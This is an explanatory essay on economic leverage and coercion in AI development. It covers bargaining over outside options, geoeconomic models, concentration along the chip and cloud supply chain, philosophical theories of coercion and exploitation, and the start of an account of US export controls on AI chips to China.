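# Economic leverage, coercion and the concentration of power in AI development

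## How economic leverage works and where it lies in AI development

Economic leverage is the ability to change another party's choice because that party would lose more than you would if dealings stopped. In AI development, governments, companies and investors use it to influence who builds advanced systems, how fast and on what terms. They can because nobody builds such a system alone. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, needs compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The company that designs those chips owns no factories. The factories that make them depend on machines from a single Dutch company, and the supply chain also relies on metals that come mostly from Chinese refineries. Whoever controls one of these steps can ask for a higher price, a change of policy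 or something else in return for keeping supplies moving.

Scholars have studied economic leverage between states since the 1940s, mostly in trade, oil and banking. Much of what they describe is ordinary bargaining, and when bargaining becomes coercion is a separate and partly moral question. The recurring concern is power concentration, in which a small group gains a growing share of control over others' choices and there are fewer ways to check or replace its members.

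### Outside options

Who has leverage over whom depends on what each side would get if they made no deal. That fallback is a party's outside option, and the better it is, the less leverage others have over that party.

Suppose an AI lab buys all its compute from one cloud company, and together they create 140 units of value a year. If they fail to agree, the lab can still make 30 by using a smaller provider, and the cloud company can make 20 by renting its machines to other customers. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 140 − 30 − 20 = 90 over what the two could make separately. If they split the surplus evenly, each adds 45 to its own fallback, so the lab ends up with 75 and the cloud company with 65.

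Now suppose the smaller provider closes. The lab's outside option falls from 30 to 0, the surplus rises to 120, and each side gets 60 on top of its outside option. The lab gets 60 and the supplier gets 80, so 15 units have moved from the lab to the supplier without anyone making a threat.

In general, if V is the joint value, a the lab's fallback and b the supplier's, an even split gives the lab (V + a − b)/2. Each party gains half a unit in the deal for every unit its fallback improves, even if it never uses the fallback, which is one reason to maintain a second supplier one hardly needs. The lab can also get less when its own fallback hasn't changed. If other labs start queuing for the same machines and the supplier's fallback rises from 20 to 50, the lab's share again drops from 75 to 60.

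The even split is an assumption that favors the lab. If the supplier could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the lab would get barely more than its fallback, which is 30 while the smaller provider is in business and nothing after it closes. The closure would then shift the whole 30 from the lab to the supplier. Real bargains fall somewhere between these two cases, and outsiders seldom know where, because both sides have reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

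### From trade to power between states

The economist Albert Hirschman applied this kind of reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) recount in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that Hirschman rejected the view that mutual gains necessarily make trade politically harmless. Even when both countries gain, one can need the trade far more than the other. If a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour that barely depends on them, stopping that trade would severely damage the small country's economy but have little effect on the neighbour's.

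Adam Smith also saw this danger, but he blamed it on bad trade policy and expected it to fade once free trade ran "in a great number of small channels" (quoted from Hirschman's discussion in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*). Hirschman did not share that confidence, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was in a few large channels. Regulators now apply the same index to companies.

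Much of the later work on trade and power looked at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, turned to the networks through which money, data and goods travel. Such networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can gather information from the flows that pass through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after the design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. Or it can shut an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect. (A chokepoint, more generally, is a supplier or place in a supply chain that many depend on and cannot soon replace.)

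A state with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. The two cases that Farrell and Newman examine differ in this respect. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers with one another, the United States and its allies could both monitor the traffic and expel a country from the network, so long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, American authorities could oblige companies to hand over information, but even with the same economy and army behind them, they could not cut other states out of the network because they had no domestic institutions for doing so.

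Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, liberal theorists of interdependence, had expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs filled the gaps. Events have better supported Farrell and Newman's view that hubs persist, but Keohane and Nye were right that there would be several. *The Weaponized World Economy* describes an age in which the United States, after two decades as the only power using chokepoints, has to defend itself against others that have found their own.

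Both effects have counterparts in AI. An office that licenses chip exports learns who wants chips and how many, and can refuse to license a sale. A cloud company can see how much computing power each customer buys, and can cut off that customer's access.

### Joining threats together

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain why a state that controls several inputs should get more out of them together than one at a time. Their paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, published in *Econometrica* in January, uses a formal model of a dominant state, which they call a hegemon.

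In the model, courts enforce cross-border contracts badly, so a firm may order inputs, receive them and then refuse to pay. The supplier's only real defence is to refuse all later orders from a firm that has cheated it. This deters cheating only while the future relationship is worth more to the firm than the unpaid bill, so suppliers have to keep orders small. Suppose the hegemon now persuades two suppliers, say a bank and a chipmaker, to act together, so that a firm that cheats one loses both. The firm then has more to lose by cheating, so the suppliers can trust it with more business, and its profits rise. Because the hegemon has created this value, it can ask for something in return, which may be money, an end to purchases from a rival or a political favour.

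What limits the charge is the target's participation constraint:

Vᵢ(Γᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Sᵢ)

Here i is the targeted firm or government, Γᵢ is the hegemon's package of a joint threat and the demands attached to it, and Sᵢ is the set of arrangements the target keeps if it refuses. V is the value the target expects in each case. The target complies only if the package leaves it at least as well off as refusing would. Clayton and colleagues call the greatest cost the hegemon can impose before the target refuses its Micro-Power.

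In the basic model, a target that refuses loses nothing it already had, so the package resembles an offer more than a threat, whatever it is called. In an extension of the model, the hegemon cuts off any target that refuses. This lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, whereas the basic version raises the left. Only the gap between the two sides matters for predicting whether the target gives in, but which side moved may matter a great deal for judging whether the hegemon has wronged anyone.

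Some demands are worth far more to the hegemon than they cost the target. When the United States pressed European firms to drop telecommunications equipment made by China's Huawei, each firm considered only its own expense. But such equipment becomes more valuable as more networks adopt it, so each European refusal also made it less attractive in places where the United States had no influence. Clayton and colleagues call the value of such demands to the hegemon its Macro-Power.

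How much power does control of an input bring? In the simplified version that Clayton and colleagues published in 2025, a hegemon cuts off goods that make up a share Ω of what the target spends on inputs. The target's loss is

β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

where σ (above 1) measures how easily the target can replace one input with another, and β how far its output grows with its inputs. With β and σ held fixed, everything turns on the logarithm. It is 0.69 when the hegemon controls half of the target's spending, 1.90 at 85 per cent, 3.00 at 95 per cent and 4.61 at 99 per cent. The ten points from 85 to 95 add nearly as much power as the thirty-five points from 50 to 85.

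Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a medium-sized economy may be able to withstand pressure if an alternative supplier has a tenth of the market. Their best example is Russia. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94 to 84 per cent in the years before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. With those shares, the simple formula above gives a fall in power of only about a third. The larger estimate comes from a fuller model, which also requires an assumption about how easily Russian firms could switch suppliers. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but both calculations show one.

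The formula assumes that a target can make up for losing one input by using more of another, which isn't true for much of AI hardware. When σ is 1 or lower, losing a single input stops production completely. Extra memory chips, for example, can't make up for a missing lithography machine. For inputs like these, a supplier's leverage depends on whether anyone else sells the same thing, and hardly at all on how much the target spends on them.

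Hegemons have reasons to limit their use of threats. A hegemon that carries out a threat usually loses a customer, so the target may doubt that it will follow through. Targets also anticipate threats and build alternatives in advance, which is wasteful for the world as a whole and weakens the hegemon's position. Clayton and colleagues therefore conclude that a hegemon can end up with more power by binding itself to use less of it, for example through an international organisation.

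### The AI supply chain, step by step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by a single economist, measures concentration along the AI supply chain using Hirschman's scale, now known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026, from raw materials to finished models. A dash marks a step for which only a leading share is available.

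| Step | Who leads | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals (gallium as the extreme case) | China, 99% of primary output | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan, 92% | – |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, the largest with 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 |
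| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest developer, 19% | about 1,150 |

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of scanners that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that other companies design. It also does most of the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of that memory. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and has others make them. The 92 per cent figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 report and deserves less trust than the newer figures.

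The index is much lower for the models than for the machines, and Akimitsu emphasizes this because most public argument about monopoly in AI concerns the models. The finding is probably right about the top of the chain. It is less reliable at the bottom, where Akimitsu is also cautious, because the figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, and leaves out everyone who buys from a developer directly. When the models are grouped by their developers' home countries instead of by firm, the index nearly doubled, from just under 3,000 in 2023 to roughly 5,500 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are now American or Chinese.

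Market share is a poor guide to leverage without an estimate of how long it would take to replace the supplier. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first output. Even where the deposit is already known, construction takes four to five years, and the refinery that must follow takes longer still. Gallium is an exception, because alumina plants already running in the West could recover it with added equipment. Nobody can give a measured time for replacing ASML's scanners, because no second maker has entered the market. A rival to TSMC would need years to build a plant, buy the same scanners and learn to run them.

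Even with enough money and chips, a lab would struggle to replace its cloud capacity quickly, because data centres need electricity. New power stations in the United States typically wait about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A lab that wants to leave its cloud company by building its own data centres would face these delays, directly or indirectly. Models are much easier to replace. An OpenRouter user can switch to a competitor's model by changing a setting, though a company that has built its products around one model would need longer.

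Most users at the end of the AI supply chain are too small to pressure a developer individually, but a very large customer can do so by threatening to stop buying. Clayton and colleagues point out that such a threat works when the seller would struggle to find other buyers. Sanctions on Russian oil, for example, achieved less than hoped because China and India bought the oil.

A supplier that controls a chokepoint can raise its price or refuse to sell. For most hardware inputs, raising the price gives little leverage. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises that cost by θ per cent, and for gallium in a chip θ is close to zero. The price of gallium could double and the chip would cost about the same, but a manufacturer without any gallium cannot make the chip at all. Governments therefore usually control such inputs through export licences,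 which are permissions to ship a controlled good abroad that a government can refuse or grant on conditions.

Antitrust law offers little help against this. An American regulator can block a merger between cloud companies, but it has no authority over a Chinese refinery and cannot create a competitor to ASML. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead. Farrell and Newman's condition about legal authority explains which governments can act at which steps. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, and the United States over Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. No government has authority over the whole chain, so one that applies pressure at one step risks retaliation at another.

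### How leverage concentrates power

The simplest way is by extraction. In the example above, the cloud company gains 15 units a year once the lab's alternative disappears, which over time makes the company richer and the lab poorer.

The other way is to use leverage to gain more of it. In the earlier example, the supplier earns 65 while the lab still has its fallback of 30. Suppose the supplier gives up 10 of that for one year in return for the lab's promise to buy nowhere else, and the smaller provider closes for lack of customers. The supplier makes 55 that year and 80 in every later one. A far-sighted lab would refuse or ask for much more than 10, since it would lose 15 a year from then on, but a lab short of cash might sign. Where many labs face the same choice, most of the harm from each deal falls on the other labs, because they lose the smaller provider too. All of them can therefore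 end up worse off even if each acts sensibly.

In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon favours, all else equal, demands that make refusal less attractive to the firms it deals with. Their equations include a term for this, which they call "Building Power". Their example is American pressure on foreign firms to rely on American financial institutions. The more firms do so, the harder it is for any one of them to break away.

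In 2017, the economist Luigi Zingales described a political version of the loop, which he called the Medici vicious cycle after the Florentine banking family. Market power gives a company money to spend on political influence and a position worth protecting. The company can then use that influence to shape the rules of its market in its favor, which adds to its market power. Akimitsu argues that this kind of economic power tends to become entrenched where the inputs to a technology are as concentrated as AI's. This general argument does not establish that any particular AI company has followed the cycle. Rivals also lobby, and customers who feel squeezed will pay for an alternative, as Russia's banks did.

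But a supplier with near-total control also has a motive to act early. A competitor's first tenth of the market would account for most of the supplier's possible loss, so the supplier has the strongest reason to buy, block or undercut that competitor while it is still small.

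## When pressure is coercion, and when it is wrong

The outside options and cost shares discussed in the previous section help predict whether a company or government will give in to pressure, but not whether that pressure is coercive. A robber and a shopkeeper both give you what you want only if you hand over money, yet only the robber is coercing you. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about what separates the two. Most would accept, as a rough definition, that coercing people means getting them to act by making a threat that leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what makes a proposal a threat, whether the threat must also be wrongful, and whether it matters how the person making it gained their power.

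### Nozick's conditions and his two baselines

Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant wrote about coercion mainly as something states do with police and prisons. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick looked instead at threats between individuals, and asked exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, traces how he arrived at seven conditions. In plainer words, they are:

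1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that this is a threat.
2. The consequence makes A a substantially worse choice for Q than it was before.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for holding back is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made a threat.
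7. Q believes that doing A and suffering the consequence would be worse than doing neither, and P believes that Q believes this.

Nozick added several of these conditions to handle odd cases. In one, a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" at a walker, who sees a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stops. The gunman has not coerced him, so Nozick added the sixth condition to exclude the case. The seventh excludes a man who tells a talkative companion that he will switch off his hearing aid at the next word. This gives the companion a reason to stop talking, but the companion would be no worse off if he continued.

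The third condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather keep it open and has committed to closing it only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. If a unionised factory would not be worth running and the employer is just telling people so, it is a warning. The difficult case is an employer who would close a unionised factory anyway but announces this to sway the vote. For Nozick this is still a warning, because the wish to influence the workers explains the announcement and not the closure. Critics doubt that threats and warnings can be separated this way, and companies that say a new law would drive them out of a country are often borderline cases.

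Under the fourth condition, a person who refuses to give in has not been coerced. Most philosophers accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, but some prefer to call an attempt coercive whether or not it works. That usage is better suited to disputes between organisations, because the target often resists, and its resistance can hardly settle whether the threat was wrong.

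All of this assumes that we can recognise a threat, which can be hard. A robber could say "your money or your life", but a drug company with a cure could make the same proposal. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline we judge it against, and otherwise it is an offer. A woman who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than normal, since people don't normally get free holidays, so the travel agent is only making an offer. A proposal that combines a reward for agreeing with a punishment for refusing counts as a threat.

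Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires, and these can differ. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since a slave who refuses gets only the beating he would have had anyway, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery.

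Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him. The rule gives the other baseline for a drug addict whose regular dealer suddenly demands that he beat someone up before he can buy his usual dose. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to sell him nothing. But the addict prefers the usual sale, and compared with that, the dealer's proposal is a threat.

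This gets both cases right, but it is unclear why the recipient's preference should decide the matter. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences count when the baselines diverge, they should always count. Yet most people would prefer free electricity, and a utility doesn't coerce customers by cutting them off when they don't pay. Harry Frankfurt pointed out a problem with using the expected course of events as the baseline. Customers usually expect to pay what they paid last time, so any shop that raises its prices would be threatening them.

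### Rights, prevention and power

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) draws on the reasoning of American courts about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent, and uses the moral baseline throughout. Under his test, a proposal is coercive if it is wrongful and leaves the person no reasonable choice but to give in. It is wrongful if the proposer will make a person who refuses worse off than that person ought to be, usually by violating a right. What is reasonable depends on the demand as well as the threat. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would still be reasonable if the demand were to commit murder.

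The test explains why an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" isn't coercing anyone, while an employer who demands sex under the same threat is. It works less well for legitimate force. Kiener's article *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. The officer has a right to make this threat but still seems to be coercing the gunman. Blackmail is also hard for the test to explain, because the blackmailer often threatens something he has a right to do, such as reporting a crime. Some defenders of moral tests reply that it can be wrong to tie an otherwise innocent act to an unrelated demand. The test needs this amendment to handle economic leverage, because a supplier usually has a right to stop selling, and the dispute is normally about what it may ask for in return for continuing.

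Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to any definition of coercion that depends on rights. He was writing about whether capitalism coerces poor workers into bad jobs, an old dispute. If coercion required a violation of rights, the two sides would first have to settle whether capitalism violates anyone's rights, and by then nobody would care whether it was also coercive. Zimmerman thought that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, so its definition should identify the loss of freedom and leave the moral judgment for later. He borrowed the example of a donor who will stop giving to a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his demand is just, but Zimmerman still considers it a coercive threat.

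Zimmerman therefore kept the expected course of events as his baseline. He accepted that the owner was making the slave an offer, but argued that some offers coerce. An offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the proposer is actively preventing the recipient from reaching it. The slave would rather be free, but the owner prevents it.

Zimmerman illustrated what prevention adds with an imagined island that has two factories, both with terrible jobs. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland and leaves him on the beach, planning to offer him work the next day. The other owner finds the man first and makes the same offer. Both exploit his misfortune, but only the kidnapper's offer is coercive. In Zimmerman's market version, a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a patient an outrageous price is coercing the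 patient, but would only be exploiting him if an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock.

The Stanford entry suggests that the disagreement may be mostly about words. The kidnapping coerces the man, and we could call the job offer exploitative rather than coercive. A more serious difficulty is that Zimmerman may not have kept morality out of his account. He considered a man who steals a car and uses it for years, until the owner takes it back and offers to return it in exchange for a chore. The owner has removed the man from the position he prefers, but had a right to do so, and Zimmerman admitted he wasn't sure whether the offer was coercive. Joan McGregor thinks it matters little how the weaker party got into trouble. In her view, the stronger party coerces if it can influence whether a weaker party that depends on it suffers some serious harm, and takes advantage of that. She would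 probably say that the second factory owner coerces as well.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz approached coercion through the value of autonomy. He argued that people are autonomous when they shape their own lives to a fair degree, which requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. One of his examples is a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. She lacks an adequate range of options because every decision she makes is about staying alive. A servant with a comfortable life and an indulgent master could have plenty of options and still lack independence. On Raz's account, a person is harmed when someone else's will comes to govern their choices, and counting their remaining options would miss this harm.

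Parts of the account are disputed. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that an adequate range of options is much harder to secure than people usually think, and that there is no plausible case for providing it to everyone. If Wall is right, a person's poor options do not by themselves show that anyone has wronged them.

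Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, groups Nozick, Wertheimer, Zimmerman and Raz together because they all focus mainly on the pressure a threat puts on its target. Anderson focuses instead on the person making the threat. In his view, to coerce people is to use a large advantage in power to stop them from acting across a wide range of their activities. On this account, police who lock a suspect in a cell are coercing him, though he makes no decision in response. Threats work because the person making them, or someone like him, has carried out such threats before. Anderson compares a bluffer to a free rider because even a bluffer depends on that record.

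Economic pressure is hard to fit into Anderson's account, because a company that loses a customer is poorer but can usually go on doing most of what it did. Anderson answers that some economic powers do disable people, such as the power to shut someone out of banking, credit and payment services, especially where a few institutions control access and act together. By the same reasoning, a supplier that cuts off a lab's compute might coerce it, since most of the lab's work would stop. But Anderson has only a rough scale for how much of someone's activity a threat must stop to count as coercion. He also largely sets aside people whose own imprudence put them in another's power, like a man who foolishly falls into a hole. A lab that bought everything from one supplier because it was cheapest would be partly in that position.

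Some of these disagreements arise because philosophers use the word "coercion" for different purposes. Kiener explains that a threat to break someone's windows may be a wrongful interference but far too small to excuse a killing, or even to cancel a contract. In *Coercion*, Garnett distinguishes coercion as a way of wronging people from coercion as something bad for them. A party can therefore be under another's control, and worse off for it, even if no one has shown that the other did wrong.

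### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2005) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The victim may agree to the deal and gain from it. For example, a boatman might come across a drowning man and agree to pull him out only in return for his life savings. The man is far better off than if the boatman had rowed past, and the boatman did not put him in the water. Zimmerman considers this exploitation without coercion, but adds that the man's promise probably doesn't bind him. Exploitation, like coercion, can therefore make a bargain void.

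It is hard to say when an advantage is unfair. Wertheimer judged fairness by comparing how two parties split the gains from a deal with how they would have split them in a competitive market. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, reports that Ruth Sample and others find this too conservative, because it takes competitive markets as the measure of fairness. The comparison is also hard to make for AI hardware, because when only one company makes a machine, nobody can observe a competitive price for it. One would have to guess what several makers would have charged, and whether any of them could have paid for the research at that price.

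Some philosophers doubt that a deal of this kind can be wrong. They argue that if A may permissibly refuse to deal with B, both would gain from a deal, and B consents to it, then the deal cannot be morally worse than no deal. Wertheimer named this the nonworseness claim, though he rejected it. It comes up most often in debates about sweatshops. A company that builds a low-paying factory in a poor country seems to do more for the people there than a company that never invests, yet it is blamed more.

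The main reply is that a right to stay out of a relationship doesn't include a right to conduct it on any terms. Nobody has to let out a spare room, but someone who does must keep the heating working, even if the tenant would take a cold room over none. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues along these lines that one can consistently call a low-wage bargain wrong and still think outsiders should leave it alone, because stopping it would do more harm. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues against this view that in many standard cases of exploitation the weaker party's consent is valid, and that if valid consent makes an act permissible, those cases aren't wrong.

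The reply shows that the nonworseness claim isn't obvious, but it doesn't settle which terms the stronger party owes. The claim applies to fewer AI supply deals than it first seems to, because it covers only deals that hurt nobody else. The exclusive contract in the previous section, for example, left every other lab with fewer options.

### Persuasion, inducement and manipulation

A cloud supplier can win a customer without coercion. It can persuade a lab by giving it reasons the lab can assess, such as test results that prove the supplier's machines are faster. It can offer an inducement, which is a benefit that makes one choice more attractive, such as free computing time. It can also manipulate the lab by bypassing its ability to assess reasons, for example by inventing another buyer to rush it into signing.

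Raz distinguished coercion, which worsens a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options unchanged but distorts how the person chooses among them. Zimmerman's discussion of why coercion is wrong helps explain why persuasion is different. A coercer relies on his victim's ability to calculate losses but ignores the victim's ability to set goals and weigh reasons of his own. Someone who persuades has to appeal to both.

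Coercion is not always easy to distinguish from manipulation or deception. Kiener describes an experiment in El Paso in which researchers fixed mirrors inside supermarket trolleys to make shoppers more aware of themselves and their weight. The mirrors steer attention, which looks like manipulation. But one critic argues that the shame they cause is also a penalty on obese shoppers who buy what they want, so the mirrors might be coercive. In business, the common borderline case is the bluff. Experienced negotiators expect each other to exaggerate their outside options, but a false claim that the other side cannot check goes beyond this. An empty threat to cut off supplies can be coercion, since Nozick and Anderson both hold that a bluff coerces if the target believes it and gives in.

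### Companies, states and sanctions

Nearly all these examples involve two people, whereas a company's founders, investors and staff may want different things. Nozick's rule uses the target's preference to pick the baseline, so applying it to a company requires deciding whose preference counts. Accounts based on how much fear or pressure the target feels don't work for a company, because it feels neither. Raz's account doesn't apply directly either, since a company has no life of its own to direct, though its employees and customers do.

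Other parts of the theories carry over better to companies and states. Companies have contracts and property, and states have treaties and territory, so Wertheimer's question of whether somebody is about to violate their rights still applies. Whether a company had a reasonable alternative depends on prices, capacity and delivery times. One can usually find out who closed off an alternative, which Zimmerman's account requires, and whether a cut-off would stop an organisation from operating, which Anderson's requires. The reason for caring about coercion carries over less easily. If coercion is wrong because of how it affects a person's freedom, then coercing a company is wrong mainly because of what happens to the people who work for it, depend on it or are trying to govern it.

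The moral baseline is less certain between states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* points out that shops and customers can tell a voluntary sale from a forced one because enforced law already settles who owns what. Governments have no comparable authority above them. A government that refuses to export something may be withholding a favour or breaking an obligation, depending on which treaties it has signed and how one reads them.

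Governments also agree to things on behalf of people who may have had no say. The philosopher Thomas Pogge describes autocrats who sell their country's natural resources, keep the proceeds and buy weapons to stay in power. Foreign courts then protect the buyer's ownership as if the population had consented. The same problem arises when a government refuses a demand, because it may lose little by holding out while its citizens lose their jobs.

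Philosophers have debated the ethics of economic pressure most directly in the case of sanctions, the restrictions on trade and finance that governments use to change another government's conduct. In 1999 Joy Gordon compared broad sanctions, such as those the United Nations imposed on Iraq in 1990, to a siege, in which the poor and the sick go hungry first while the rulers and their soldiers eat. She argued that such sanctions violate the rule against targeting civilians in war and treat a population as a mere means of influencing its leaders. George Lopez replied that she had generalised from an extreme case. He argued that governments can freeze leaders' bank accounts or stop arms sales with much less harm to others, and that the alternative to sanctions is sometimes war. In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), Cécile Fabre defended sanctions, within limits, as a way to protect human rights.

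A further defence is that a country which stops trading merely withholds its own goods, to which nobody else has a right. Zimmerman's distinction limits this defence. A besieging army stops everyone else from selling bread to the city, as well as refusing to sell its own. Similarly, a government that punishes foreign companies for supplying the target prevents it from going elsewhere, while one that only refuses to export its own products does not. Gordon's siege comparison is therefore much stronger against the first kind of sanction. The wishes of the people who will suffer also matter. The African National Congress called for sanctions against apartheid South Africa, knowing that black South Africans would lose jobs. Such consent answers part of Gordon's objection, though a movement's leaders cannot consent for everyone put out of work.

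### One supplier, three proposals

Suppose a lab buys four-fifths of its compute from one supplier and the rest from a smaller rival. Moving the larger share elsewhere would take more than a year. The contract with the main supplier is about to end, and both sides had expected to renew it, but the supplier has no legal duty to do so. The supplier might ask for 30 per cent more. It might offer to renew only if the lab stops buying from the rival. Or it might renew on the old terms and offer a discount if the lab agrees to develop its next models more slowly.

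| Account | Higher price | Cut-off unless the lab drops the rival | Discount for slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive | Coercive if the demand is wrongful | Not coercive |
| Zimmerman | Coercive if the supplier closed off cheaper sellers | Coercive | Not coercive at a genuine normal price |
| Anderson | Usually not coercive | Coercive if it would disable the lab | Not coercive |

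Nozick's verdict on the price rise is the least convincing in the table. It follows from the rule he used for the addict. The lab expected the old price and prefers it to having no claim on the supplier, so the old price becomes the baseline. Wertheimer would answer that the lab has no right to last year's price, so the rise may be exploitation but isn't coercion. Zimmerman would ask why no one sells for less. The supplier is like the trader who cornered the penicillin if it bought up the other sellers in order to raise its prices, but not if its costs have risen or it built better data centres than anyone else.

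The accounts differ more sharply on the cut-off. Zimmerman would treat it as a threat like the donor's, without requiring anyone to show that the supplier did wrong. For Wertheimer, the answer depends on whether the supplier may use its freedom not to renew to get rid of a competitor. If competition law forbids such terms, or if it is wrong to tie renewal to them, the proposal passes the first part of his test. It probably passes the second too, because the rival cannot replace four-fifths of the lab's compute in time. Anderson would look at how much of the lab's work would stop, and at whether the supplier had built up its position or the lab had drifted into dependence. If the lab gave in, it would have no second supplier the next time the contract ended. Because the first supplier would have caused this, even an ordinary price rise would begin to look coercive by Zimmerman's standard.

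The discount is not coercive on any of the four accounts, so long as the price without it is the real normal price. A supplier could raise its price from 100 to 125 in January, then offer a 20 per cent discount in March that returns the lab to paying 100. This would resemble, on a small commercial scale, Zimmerman's example of a dictator who takes away his subjects' liberties and returns them one by one as rewards. Joel Feinberg, who judged coercion by the pressure on the person choosing, would allow that a large enough discount could coerce even without such a trick. Most philosophers resist that view because it would make every very good offer coercive.

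A discount offered to a lab for slowing development may be objectionable even if it coerces nobody. If the supplier also develops AI models, it is paying a competitor to slow down, and the lab's customers bear some of the harm without having agreed to the deal. If slower development makes the lab's models safer, people outside the deal may benefit instead. We can learn little about either effect from whether the lab consented.

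### Four questions for any case

Each of these disagreements turns on a fact or a judgment that one can look for in a real dispute:

1. What is the baseline? The usual course of events and the morally required one may give different answers, and the parties will often each choose the one that suits them.
2. Was there a reasonable alternative? This depends on how long it would take to switch and what it would cost, and also on who removed the other options.
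3. Did the party have a right to make the demand? A right to stop dealing does not settle this, because the demand may concern something that is none of the stronger party's business.
4. Who else bears the cost? Customers, workers, competitors and citizens can lose from a threat that their company or government resists, and also from a bargain that it freely accepts.

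## American controls on AI chips for China

Nvidia once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. No Chinese company could make AI chips as good in anything like the same numbers, and the American government has legal authority over Nvidia. It also claims authority over AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Chinese developers could not avoid its controls by ordering from Taiwan. The American government first used this leverage to keep the best chips out of China. Since 2025 it has also traded permission to buy some of them for money and for concessions from Beijing.

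### From denial to bargaining

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security started requiring licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Its stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips, or to make those "critical for military advantage". The United States attached no demand to the controls, so China could not get them lifted by making a concession.

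Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips just below the limits, and a year later the bureau lowered the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the H100, could be up to 6.7 times as fast, but the H20 had plenty of high-bandwidth memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025), the H20 still outperformed nearly everything Chinese factories could make in volume.

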